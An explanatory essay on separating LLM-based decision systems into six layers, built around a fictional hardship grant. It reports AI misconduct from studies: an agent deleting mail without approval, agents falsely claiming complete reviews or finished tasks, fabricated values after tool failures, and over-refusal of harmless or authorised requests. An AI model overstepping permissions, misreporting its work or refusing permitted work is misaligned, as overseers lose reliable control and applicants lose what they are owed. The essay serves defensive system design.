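# Separating generation, retrieval, validation, policy, execution and audit in decision systems that use language models

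## What are the layers, and what is each one forbidden to do?

A decision system is the people, records, rules and software an organisation uses to decide individual cases, such as whether to pay a benefit, accept a contract clause, renew a prescription or release a payment. A large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text) can do part of the reading and writing. It can search the files, pick out the relevant figures, state the rule, draft the reasons and, if it has access to other software, carry out the decision.

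An organisation can technically hand all of that to one model in one run. Varun Raj, a cloud and AI engineering executive, argues in TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution* that many businesses have done so. Retrieval, reasoning and action then run in a single path, sometimes within milliseconds, and nobody can review the decision before it takes effect. The article is an opinion piece without figures, but it is easy to construct an example of the problem.

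### The grant case

A fictional hardship grant has a monthly income limit of 2,000. The limit rises to 2,600 for people with a registered disability, unless their savings exceed 16,000. The award is the applicant's limit minus their income, up to 400, and an officer must sign any award above 300.

An applicant has a monthly income of 2,180, a registered disability and savings of 15,400. The savings are below 16,000, so the higher limit of 2,600 applies. The income is 420 below that limit, the cap reduces this to 400, and an officer has to sign because 400 is above 300.

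Suppose one model handles the case from end to end, and the applicant receives a letter of refusal because an income of 2,180 exceeds the limit of 2,000. At least four faults would produce exactly this letter. The search may have missed the disability registration. It may have found an old edition of the rules that predates the higher limit. The model may have received the right rules but skipped the clause on disability. Or it may have misread the savings as 16,400, which brings the limit back down to 2,000. Each fault needs a different repair, probably by a different person, and the letter doesn't show which repair is needed.

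*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, finds no reliable link between how an answer sounds and whether evidence supports it. It also points out that a database without a matching record returns nothing, whereas a language model returns an answer anyway.

A system's explanation of what went wrong is itself generated text. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes experiments in which auditor models read reports that other agents had filed on their own work, and accepted whatever origin of the error those reports proposed. Deleting the one clause that named the origin improved results by 41.2 points where the reports had been wrong and lowered them by 14.7 points where they had been right. Both test settings were synthetic, and the drop appeared in only one of them. Still, an auditor needs evidence that does not come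 from the party under audit, which a single path does not produce.

### Six layers

A layer is a part of the decision system with one responsibility, a defined input and output, and a list of things it may not do. This section describes six layers.

| Layer | Job | Output | Prohibited behaviour | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Read the material and propose statements, values, actions and drafts | Candidates | Approving its own candidates; writing to the case file or the payment system | Model provider for the model; application developer for the prompts and the choice of model |
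| Retrieval | Find the records and rules that bear on the case | Sources, each with an evidence pointer | Interpreting, merging or paraphrasing sources; returning text without its pointer | Application developer for the search; keeper of each register for its contents |
| Validation | Test whether candidates are well formed, supported and consistent | Accepted or rejected candidates, with reasons | Correcting or completing a candidate; deciding the case | Application developer |
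| Policy | Apply the written rules to the accepted facts | A verdict, with the version of the rules | Looking for facts or assuming missing ones; changing the rules; carrying out the verdict | The body that issues the rules, and whoever signs off their translation into code |
| Execution | Carry out an authorised action | The effect, and a receipt for it | Acting without a valid authorisation; changing the amount or the payee | Deploying organisation; the officer who signs, where the rules require one |
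| Audit | Record what each layer received and returned | The audit record | Altering or deleting entries; approving or starting an action | Deploying organisation as a corporate body, through someone outside the team that runs the other layers |

In the grant case, retrieval returns the payslip, the entry in the disability register, the bank statement and the current edition of the grant rules. Each comes with an evidence pointer, a reference to the exact source, version and place. Whether the register entry counts as a "registered disability" for this grant requires interpretation, and a retrieval component that settled it silently would be deciding part of the case.

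The model then proposes candidates. A candidate is a statement, value or action that has no effect until another layer accepts it, such as "monthly income 2,180, payslip, line 4". The validator, the component that tests candidates, compares that number with line 4 of the payslip. Ordinary software runs this deterministic check, which always gives the same verdict on the same input. If the model has written savings of 16,400 but the bank statement shows 15,400, the check fails and the validator returns the candidate to the model. The validator must not correct the value itself, because nobody would then have checked the new value.

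A policy engine is software that applies a versioned set of written rules to stated facts and returns a verdict. Here the verdict is an award of 400 with a signature required. The engine must not change the facts or fill in missing ones. If the savings figure is missing, it must return "incomplete", because assuming zero would give the higher limit to people who may not qualify for it.

The execution layer makes the payment, but only after it passes an enforcement point, a component that blocks any action without a valid authorisation. For this award, the authorisation consists of the verdict and the signature of an officer whose mandate covers the award. A mandate is the recorded scope within which a person, body or program may make binding decisions. If the service that verifies signatures is down, the payment waits, because the system refuses an action when it cannot complete a check.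 Engineers call this failing closed.

The audit layer keeps the audit record, a protected account of inputs, versions, verdicts, approvals and effects from which someone can later reconstruct the decision. With this record, a reviewer can distinguish the four faults behind the refusal letter. A missing register entry is visible in what retrieval returned, and an outdated rule is visible in the version number attached to the verdict. A skipped disability clause would now be an error in the rule code, which anyone can reproduce by running the engine again. A misread savings figure would appear beside a check that either failed or should have failed but passed.

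The last column of the table adapts the allocation that Chaturvedi and colleagues propose for a coarser scheme of four layers: foundation model, application logic, human review, and governance and redress. They consider the foundation model layer the weakest point, because an organisation can give orders to its own developers and reviewers but not to the company that supplies the model. It can only choose another model, negotiate contract terms and rely on whatever duties regulators place on the supplier. They also assume that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, and they say the scheme needs extending for systems that act on their own.

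### Prohibitions and instructions

A prohibited behaviour is something the system's design prevents a layer from doing, whatever its instructions say. A prompt can forbid the same behaviour, but a model can fail to follow the prompt.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to a real mailbox and told it to suggest deletions but do nothing without approval. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent began deleting mail, apparently after losing the instruction while compressing a large inbox to fit the model's working memory. An agent with permission to read messages but not delete them could not have deleted any mail, even after losing the instruction.

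Putting a policy in the prompt greatly reduces violations, but not enough to rely on it when paying out money. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests written to make it break a policy, for example by transferring more than the permitted amount. The model carried out a violating call in more than 98% of these episodes without the policy in its prompt, and in 13 to 15% with it. With the policy, the model also refused about 9% of harmless requests.

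The effect of an instruction also depends on things that should not matter. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) put the same rule either in the user's message or in a document in the agent's working environment. All 12 models broke the rule more often when it was in the document. The violation rate rose from 12.9% to 64.9% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model, but by only 0.5 to 5.2 percentage points for the six most compliant models. Grant rules are normally in documents, so the document condition is the more realistic one. In *SOCpilot* (2026), which covers responses to computer security incidents, the same policy text made violations slightly rarer for GPT-5.2 and much more common for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), coding agents broke an average of 7.7 of a project's contribution policies per run, and giving them the policies reduced the average to 6.6.

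de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, give a reason for this. If the same model both interprets a policy and judges whether it has complied, then "the policy functions as a recommendation, not a constraint". The two, who work at the bank Santander's AI lab, ran 300 invented banking cases through Llama 3.1 70B, first with the policy as text only and then with extra controls outside the model. Among these were fixed gates that took some decisions away from it: a case with a sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9, for example, ended in a refusal before the model saw it. Accuracy rose from 42% to 91%. The comparison flatters the gates, because rules on the same variables also determined the correct answers. A second result is more telling. With text only, 27% of the model's referrals to a human contained nothing the human could use,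 and among the referrals that the model still wrote under the gated regime the share was around 41%. The gates had not improved its writing at all. They had taken the clear cases out of its hands.

The simplest way to enforce a prohibition is to withhold a capability. In *Trident* (2026), a design for agents that handle untrusted material, the only model that reads raw outside data has no tools, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot make that model call one. Another way is to withhold an input. The Trident model that writes the policy sees the user's request, a root policy and the tool definitions, but never the outside data, so that data cannot influence the rules. Write permissions similarly limit which layers can change records.

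The remaining method is to check each action before it runs. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) translated written customer-service policies into a gate of ordinary software that allows or blocks each tool call an agent makes. The agent, a 26-billion-parameter model, already had the policy in its prompt. With the gate in place, the share of its data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on simulated airline cases and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail cases.

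A gate enforces its rules exactly as written, including any mistakes. When Yu and colleagues had a language model extract the rules, it turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. No conversation could have got past that step. A false denial is the refusal of an action or claim that should have gone through, and a built-in prohibition can produce false denials as reliably as it prevents violations. For a hardship grant, a false denial is a serious harm in itself.

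### Where the idea comes from

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive act. Accountants used it long before computers. In a well-run accounts office, the clerk who enters an invoice does not approve it, the person who approves it does not release the payment, and someone else reconciles the bank statement. Fraud then takes at least two people, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) applies the rule to agents that run commands on a computer, dividing the work among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an independent auditor. The agent cannot write to the gate, the gate's policy file or the ledger.

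Computer security arrived at a similar design while solving a different problem, how users with different clearances could share one machine. James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force described a reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and data and decides whether to allow each access. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, sums up its three conditions: the system always invokes it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test. A language model cannot meet the third condition, which is why designs such as *Trident* use several models but still send every model output through a reference monitor made of ordinary code.

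Three years later Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles for protecting information in computers, and much of the present vocabulary comes from it. Complete mediation requires every action of a given kind to pass through the enforcement point. Fail-safe defaults, the origin of failing closed, mean that the system refuses an action unless it has been permitted. Least privilege gives each component only the access its job needs, and separation of privilege requires two keys instead of one. Yu and colleagues remark that current defences for agents largely restate these principles.

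Access control later separated deciding from enforcing. A policy decision point decides whether a request is allowed, and a policy enforcement point, located where the data or the action is, applies that decision. Goujon notes that the "zero trust" architecture from NIST, the US standards institute, has three parts: one decides, one issues the credential for the session and one enforces. The blog post *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) applies the split to language models. Authorisation determines which data the model may see before the prompt is assembled, and the prompt stays within that limit. In the grant office, a caseworker's question about one applicant would never bring another applicant's bank statement into the model's context, however the caseworker phrased it.

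### Why six?

Other published schemes draw the lines elsewhere, and two of them happen to have seven layers with almost nothing in common.

Goujon, an architect at IBM, designed the AAM/5C model for large computing environments that agents run mostly on their own. Its first three layers receive and route signals but make no decisions. Layer 4, where the language models reason, proposes an action. Layer 6 checks the proposal against a signed policy and gives a verdict, but cannot issue a permit. Layer 5 issues the permit, a token tied to that verdict and valid for one action. An enforcement point verifies the token before the layer that holds the resource carries out the action. The model thus splits the single policy layer in the table above into two. Audit has no layer of its own; the enforcement point logs each action before passing it on. Human oversight sits outside the stack, with the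 people who write and amend the policies. The model is conceptual, and Goujon marks its performance figures as design targets and reports no measurements.

*Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making* (Bechmann and Albrechtsen, 2026) describes seven layers for pharmaceutical manufacturers working under good manufacturing practice (GMP): input guardrails, retrieval of domain knowledge, choice of model, fine-tuning, output guardrails, monitoring, and explainability and transparency. The paper says that these controls, stacked along one workflow, make up for gaps in each other, and that not every use needs all seven. The choice of model and its fine-tuning are finished before the first case arrives. No layer has the exclusive power to approve a decision. A customer complaint could pass through all seven, and the model's classification would become the decision once it cleared the guardrails.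 That may be acceptable for sorting complaints into categories, but it involves no separation in the sense of the table above.

Testing needs fewer layers, and *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) uses three: guardrails and policy, prompt construction and retrieval, and the surrounding application with its users. Retrieval and generation share a layer, which would make it hard to tell whether a search missed the disability register or the model ignored it. One of Zhou's tests separates the two by checking both whether the system fetched the right documents and whether the answer agrees with them. *Policy-as-Skill* (2026) gives each type of decision a written contract that lists, among other things, the permitted sources, the required evidence, the triggers for human review and what happens when evidence is missing. The rule-based controller and the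 audit checks are optional modules that an organisation can switch on separately, which gives four variants of the same system.

The number of layers depends on what they are for. Six suits a decision about a person's claim because each layer can fail in its own way and needs its own repair, even though the application developer is responsible for all or part of three layers and the deploying organisation for two. A small grants office could reasonably run validation and policy as one program, provided both are ordinary software, since neither proposes anything or pays anyone. But merging generation with policy would let the same component suggest 400 and approve it, and if execution could write to the audit record, it could erase the evidence of a wrong payment.

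## What may the language model assert?

A language model can write "savings are 15,400", "the officer has approved the award" or "the applicant is eligible", but the wording doesn't show which of these statements people can rely on. The system therefore has to record each statement's standing separately from its text. Four standings are enough for the grant case.

| Standing | What it takes | Grant case |
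|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The model puts the statement forward | "Savings 15,400, bank statement, page 2" |
| Supported by a source | The pointer leads to a real passage, and the passage bears the statement out | Page 2 shows a closing balance of 15,400 |
| Validated | The validator also finds the statement well formed and consistent with the rest of the file | The account is the applicant's, the month is right, and no other document gives a different balance |
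| Decided | A person, body or program with a mandate gives a binding answer | An award of 400, signed by an officer |

The model alone can produce only candidates, because every other standing depends on something outside its output. A document has to contain the passage, a test has to run, or an officer has to sign. If the model writes that one of these happened, that statement is also only a candidate. A model with access to tools can start a test itself, but the standing still comes from the test program's record, whether or not the model mentions the test. A more capable model would write true reports more often, but someone would still have to check the record to know which reports were true.

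*Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (Stoyanov and Ilieva, 2026) expresses a similar separation as a condition on scientific claims: P(g) = 1 ⟹ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅. P(g) = 1 means that researchers present claim g as warranted, V(g) = 1 means that they have completed the required examination of it, and R(g) is the set of people who take responsibility for it. A language model cannot belong to R(g). The condition is the same however much of the work models did. V(g) = 1 is weaker than "validated" in the table, since researchers can complete an examination and conclude that the claim lacks support. The framework is a proposal about responsibility and contains no measurements.

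### Four things the model must not assert

**The language model may not assert that a rule contains something no source shows.** The risk is greatest when retrieval has missed the right rule. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tests this with court cases by leaving the authority the court relied on out of the candidates given to the model. Neither language models nor decision models, which attach probabilities to the options, were reliable alone. Pairing them halved the strongest language model's wrong citations. In the grant office, a model given an old edition of the rules might add a higher limit for disabled applicants because many such schemes have one. It would be right about the limit only by luck, and in most schemes it would get the amount wrong.

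Facts raise the same problem. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested how Gemini 2.5 Flash responds when asked for a value it can get only from a tool, and the tool returns nothing usable. In 14.1% of cases, the model stated a value or invented a reason for withholding it. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% when the tool reported success and returned a redacted value. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, so the rates may not carry over to newer ones. The result matters for tool design, because a model is more likely to invent an entry when a disability register returns "ok" with a blank one than when it reports an error.

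A language model's statement that its own output has been checked may be false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing folders of files, all small enough to fit in the model's context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The test was lenient, because it counted a file as opened on the basis of a single distinctive line. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem is not limited to older systems.

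**The language model may not assert that approval was given.** In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026), one model kept notes on who was allowed to do what, and a second model acted on the notes. In one case an approver let a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrowed the permission to lunches. An accounting entry later listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the first model wrote the refreshments back into the permission. Nobody was attacking the system. When the notes were structured records updated step by step, they wrongly showed permission for up to 45.4% of the unauthorised requests. The second model then acted on the false permission in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the notes, it did so in 1 of 390. A better second model would have helped little, because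 this one was following its instructions correctly. The enforcement point in the grant office has to look up the officer's signature where the officer recorded it, and ignore any summary of it.

A statement that an action was carried out, such as "Payment sent", should come only from the receipt that the execution layer produces. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of completion with the actual state of the system they worked on. The rate of false success ranged from 13% to 89% depending on the model. In one of the two test environments, agents looked up the current state, changed nothing and reported that the task was done. Models used as judges often accepted such claims because a long series of steps looked like work.

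### Restricting the output

The most direct way to stop these assertions is to give the model no field for them. In the grant case, the application developer writes a schema, which lists the permitted fields and the type of value each may hold. It has fields for income, savings and disability registration, but none for eligibility, approval or payment. Constrained decoding enforces the schema as the model writes by blocking any text that would break it, so the model cannot output a field called "eligible". It could still write the word in a free-text comment, so no other layer may take input from comments.

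A schema constrains the form of a value but does almost nothing to make it true. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from text into a given schema. GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.9% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values matched the reference. In one case, a target market aged "15 to 35 years" in a meeting transcript became "25 to 35", an error no format check would detect. The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat, since "United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American". The company behind the benchmark also has its own extraction model among the 21. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) isolates the effect of enforcing a schema on calls to software tools. For the Llama and Mistral models tested, whose format was already valid, enforcement changed accuracy by 0.0 points. For Qwen3-8B, it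 raised valid format by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 5.5.

A schema can also force the model to invent a value, for example when "savings" must contain a number but the bank statement is missing. Each field therefore needs a permitted value for "not found". Sethi and colleagues tried a version of this by adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to state whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED before it answered. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Of the 688 test items, 92 improved and one got worse. A required field enforces this more firmly than a prompt does, although the model can still fill it in wrongly.

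When output breaks the schema, something other than the model should decide what happens next. O'Neill (2026), in *Grounded Inference*, assigns this decision to ordinary software called an encapsulator. It blocks the faulty output, returns an error message and allows a fixed number of new attempts, for example three. If those fail, it passes the case to a person. O'Neill rejects asking the model to find its own errors, citing earlier research in which models without an outside check often changed correct answers into wrong ones. O'Neill argues for this design but reports no trial of it.

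### Pointers, assumptions and copied values

Every value also needs an evidence pointer. The schema can limit the pointers to documents that retrieval returned for this case, so the model cannot cite a document that does not exist. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) goes further and proposes a new type of model. Every statement in its output would either lead back to an accepted claim or a recorded operation, or be labeled as a proposal awaiting validation. Otherwise, the model would refuse to make the statement. The grant office can adopt the same rule with an ordinary model by having software reject any field that has neither a pointer nor a label.

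The model may assert an assumption if it labels it as one. Suppose the latest payslip is for March and the grant is for April. The model may propose an April income of 2,180, but it must label the figure as an assumption because no payslip covers April. The policy engine does not use the figure until an officer accepts it or a new payslip arrives. Without the label, the model could only omit the figure or present the March payslip as evidence of April income.

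Finally, software rather than the model should copy the values. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that models often make errors when copying text from their input. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced contract clauses exactly in 56% of cases, though some failures may have come from picking the wrong clause or from formatting, which were also part of the task. On random key strings, which test copying more directly, three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters got 43 to 67% right. One changed a capital P to lowercase in the middle of a key. The models also continued past the end of the passage they were meant to copy. CopyGen, an add-on that steers the model towards the source text, raised exact matches across all four tasks from 51.9% to 70.3%, a large improvement but still far too low for bank balances.

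An easier approach is for the model to output only the location, "statement page 2, closing balance", and for a program to copy 15,400 from there into the field. The resulting candidate is "savings 15,400, statement page 2", and the model cannot have mistyped the number. The model can still choose the wrong location, such as the opening balance, in which case the program will copy that balance instead.

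### Moghaddam's argument graph

These devices handle one value at a time. A decision also needs the values to fit together, with no required step missing. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a structure for this in which the model drafts an argument and ordinary software decides whether it may enter the official record.

The argument graph, AG, is a network of six types of node:

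- A claim is a proposition that needs justification, such as "savings are below 16,000".
- A rule is a formal requirement that constrains claims, such as the savings condition in the grant rules.
- Evidence is an excerpt from an admissible source, such as page 2 of the bank statement.
- An assumption is a premise that the available evidence does not fully support, such as the April income.
- An inference, or strategy, links smaller claims to a larger one.
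- An uncertainty node qualifies a claim, for example with a confidence level or a known gap. It cannot replace evidence.

A validator then tests the predicate Valid(AG, Π), where Π is the set of rules, procedures and governance constraints currently in force. Valid holds only if the graph meets all five conditions:

1. **Evidence completeness:** every claim links to at least one evidence node, or carries an explicit label as an assumption that needs human approval.
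2. **Evidence admissibility:** every evidence node comes from an authorised class of source and lies within the permitted scope for data use.
3. **Rule coverage:** each type of top-level claim has all the smaller claims and procedural steps that it requires.
4. **Local non-contradiction:** no claims conflict directly under the chosen consistency rules. Where there is a conflict, the graph has to show it as a rebuttal or attack.
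5. **Provenance completeness:** every node the model generated links to the model version, the prompt version, the set of retrieved documents and any human edits.

Moghaddam's procedure starts by organising the case file into people, events and relationships, and retrieving evidence. The model drafts a graph in the required schema, software parses it, and the validator runs the test. If the graph passes, the system stores it with a record of how it was produced. If it fails, the validator lists the violated conditions. The system may then retrieve more evidence, have the model redraft the argument or ask a person to correct it, before running the test again.

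In the grant case, a draft might claim that the limit of 2,600 applies, citing only the disability entry. The draft fails the rule coverage check because that limit also depends on savings. The validator reports the missing claim, the model adds "savings 15,400" with a pointer to the statement, and the second draft passes.

Moghaddam argues from the design and from worked examples, and does not measure performance, such as how often models produce valid graphs, how many repairs they need or how many false claims get through. If the validator works as specified, the design guarantees that every claim entering the record is either linked to evidence or labelled as an assumption. Moghaddam acknowledges that turning policies into checkable constraints can lose context, and that a valid graph does not make the underlying rules fair.

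Two details need changing for the grant office. Moghaddam's example of a claim is that an eligibility criterion "is satisfied", but here the policy engine draws that conclusion, and the model should supply only the facts. The algorithm also sets no limit on repairs, so it needs one like O'Neill's three attempts. The limit should be low because, if the model is told that a claim lacks evidence, it can clear the error by attaching any admissible document, whether or not it is relevant.

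### What a pointer leaves open

Evidence completeness requires a link, which shows only that the model cited something. Software can easily confirm that page 2 exists and contains 15,400, but it is harder to confirm that this figure represents all of the applicant's savings, because the applicant may have a second account. The disability entry is harder still to confirm, because it may be genuine and correctly quoted but record an assessment that has since expired, or a category that does not qualify for this grant.

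In these errors, the cited source does not support the claim, and they occur even when the source is real. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites earlier tests in which the cited page supported the claim in 78 to 94% of cases, depending on the research agent. The rate may well be higher for a grant file, which is much smaller and more uniform than the web, but the remaining errors would be of the same type.

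A citation can also be correct and still misrepresent how the model got its answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes a model that writes an answer it already had, then searches the retrieved passages for one that fits. This hardly matters for the savings figure, because the applicant is entitled to a correct figure however the model found it. It matters more for the reasons in a refusal letter. If the model produced the refusal before collecting passages, the letter would cite real evidence that the decision did not depend on, and it could omit evidence in the applicant's favour.

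The best defence is to keep claims narrow and specific. "Closing balance 15,400 on 31 March" requires little interpretation of the source passage, whereas "the applicant has limited means" requires a great deal. Where interpretation is unavoidable, as with the disability category, the officer has to follow the pointer and read the passage.

### Recommendations without a correct answer

Some useful outputs have no passage to compare with. An officer might ask whether to phone an applicant about a missing payslip or send a letter. The rules are silent and either choice could be reasonable. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing how far such a recommendation holds up when the question changes. They use four tiers of tests:

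- T0 repeats the same question to see whether the answer stays the same.
- T1 changes the wording but keeps the decision, for instance by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse.
- T2 narrows the question, for instance to applicants with impaired hearing.
- T3 broadens it or moves it to a related setting, such as applicants for all benefits.

A recommendation that first reverses at T0 or T1 gets the label "No Warrant", at T2 "Conditional Warrant", and at T3 "Basic Warrant". One that never reverses gets "Strong Warrant". The label helps the officer see what to find out next. For example, if the advice to phone reverses for people with impaired hearing, the officer should check whether this applicant has impaired hearing.

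Vardi and Sedoc ran the tests on seven models, using 100 two-way choices. GPT-5.6 Sol received No Warrant on 25 of them and Llama 3.1 8B on 81. A model's stated confidence was a poor substitute for the tests. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100% confidence when asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat venue, but both failed T0 and T1.

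There were no correct answers to compare against, so the labels could only be validated indirectly. For six of the seven models, stronger warrant correlated significantly (0.37 to 0.59) with more agreement among people who answered the same questions. On 40 further questions, experts had set or confirmed the category in advance, and the label matched it exactly in 30 to 60% of cases, depending on the model. These results are reasonable evidence that the labels capture something, but they are too weak to justify deciding a case on one label alone. T3 added no significant information about human agreement beyond the other tiers, although few recommendations got far enough for it to make a difference.

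The tests can overstate warrant because they try only some of the possible variations. They cover only choices between two options and take about 30 extra queries per recommendation. A model that keeps the same answer under every variation could also receive Strong Warrant for everything. A recommendation with Strong Warrant is therefore still a candidate, though the rating gives useful information about its stability.

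The tests also do not justify allowing "eligible" back into the model's output. A model using the outdated limit of 2,000 would probably refuse the applicant every time, however often the office repeated or reworded the question. Eligibility has a correct answer under the rules, and the policy engine should determine it.

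## What can the retrieval layer vouch for?

A language model's training data does not include information about an individual applicant, and the rules may have changed since it was trained, so a decision system has to give it the relevant documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and puts them in the model's prompt. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) explains that this is inadequate for law because an answer can depend on whether a provision was valid on a particular date, which similarity of meaning does not show.

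A decision needs five things from a passage:

| Property | Question | What establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Does it bear on this case? | Reading; similarity is only an estimate |
| Authoritative | Does it come from a source that counts for this decision? | Metadata: the issuer, compared with a list of accepted sources |
| In force | Did it apply on the date that matters? | Metadata: the dates between which each clause is valid |
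| Permitted | May this user see it? | Metadata: the access list, the user's role and the user's cases |
| Supportive | Does it bear out the statement that cites it? | Reading; software can confirm only that a quotation or number is there |

Metadata is the information stored about a passage, as opposed to its text. If the metadata is correct, software can use it to establish authority, validity and permission without interpreting the text. Relevance and support depend on meaning, so a person or a model has to read the text.

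A source's authority needs its own check because the closest match to a query is often not the most authoritative source. A staff newsletter that explains the grant in plain language may match an officer's question more closely than the rules do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes lists of allowed sources and labels of origin among the defences for retrieval. Someone with a mandate has to write the list of allowed sources, because a search engine can't decide questions about the grant, such as whether a doctor's letter can replace an entry in the disability register.

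### An outdated rule

Suppose the savings limit was 15,000 until the end of last year, when a new edition of the rules raised it to 16,000. Both editions are still in the document store. Retrieval returns the old one, and the policy engine loads the matching rule set. The applicant's savings of 15,400 exceed the old limit, so the higher income limit does not apply and the verdict is a refusal instead of an award of 400.

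Every later layer works correctly. The model finds the right line of the bank statement, the validator confirms the figure, the engine applies the edition it loaded, and the letter cites a real clause. No officer has to sign a refusal. The audit record contains the edition number, but probably no one will look at it unless the applicant appeals.

Similarity search is poorly suited to preventing this. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally close to the question. The paper cites a test in which VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions, answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

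The model is unlikely to catch the error either. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. They gave models a genuine but outdated document on questions the models had answered correctly without it. With the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct medical answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. When the models were told to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. A grant system also tells the model to follow the documents, and the model is less likely to know the savings limit of a local grant than a change in medical guidance.

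Adding dates to the documents helped only a little. Stating when the old guidance stopped applying made Qwen2.5-72B switch to the current answer in all 50 test pairs, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. An edition of the grant rules therefore needs an end date as well as a publication date.

Removing the wrong versions before the search starts is safer still. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, did this for German statutes. Their software takes the date of the events from the question, excludes every version of a provision that was not in force on that date, and searches the rest. On 113 questions that depended on an older version of one provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome in 35% of cases without documents, 64% with web search and about 80% with the date filter. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 50%, 47% and 73%. Even with the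 filter, the models' reasoning was fully correct only about half the time.

The newest version is not always the right one. In one of their questions, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 cost a company 1.2 million euros. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at 1 million. The cap is now 1.5 million, so a system that always uses current law would award the full 1.2 million, which is 200,000 too much. Models that use web search tend to make this mistake, and they did markedly better on recent events than on older ones. The grant rules have to specify which date counts, such as the date of application or the month of the award, and the filter has to use that date.

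The filter should also apply to individual clauses. *TimelyRAG* (2026) argues that a single date for the whole document is too coarse, because an amendment can change one clause and leave the rest as they were, or apply retroactively. For example, a document dated January might have a savings clause that changed in March.

### Access rights come before the text

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an insurance officer who may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. It compares three ways to enforce this: keep restricted documents in a separate store, filter by access labels during the search, or search everything and remove the forbidden passages afterwards. The last is the easiest to build but the weakest, because the store has already released the text and only the removal step keeps it from the model.

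Measurements mostly support checking permissions before ranking. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which 86.1% of queries exposed unauthorised text when permissions were checked after the search. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), retrieval without access limits put forbidden items into 82% of the contexts it assembled for the model. Checking permissions before ranking reduced this to zero in 200,000 contexts, and the search still found just as much of the material the user was entitled to see. A late filter also let nothing forbidden through in that experiment, so it can work if it is built well, but nothing else catches the text if it fails.

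Once forbidden text is in the prompt, only the model's own judgement can keep it from the user. In *SudoBench* (2026), models that had information about who was authorised refused 86% of unauthorised requests, but completed only about 62% of authorised ones. Some refused merely because a resource looked sensitive. Newer models are better but not reliable. On one group of 12 tasks in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents respect authorisation in company systems, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 86.1% of runs.

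*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a safe order of steps for retrieval. The search first returns only the identifiers of possible documents. A gate built from ordinary software then compares each document's label with the user's role and assigned cases. The system fetches the permitted text and shows it to the model only after this check. The gate never reads the request, so no phrasing can widen access. The model has no credentials of its own and can access only what its user can access.

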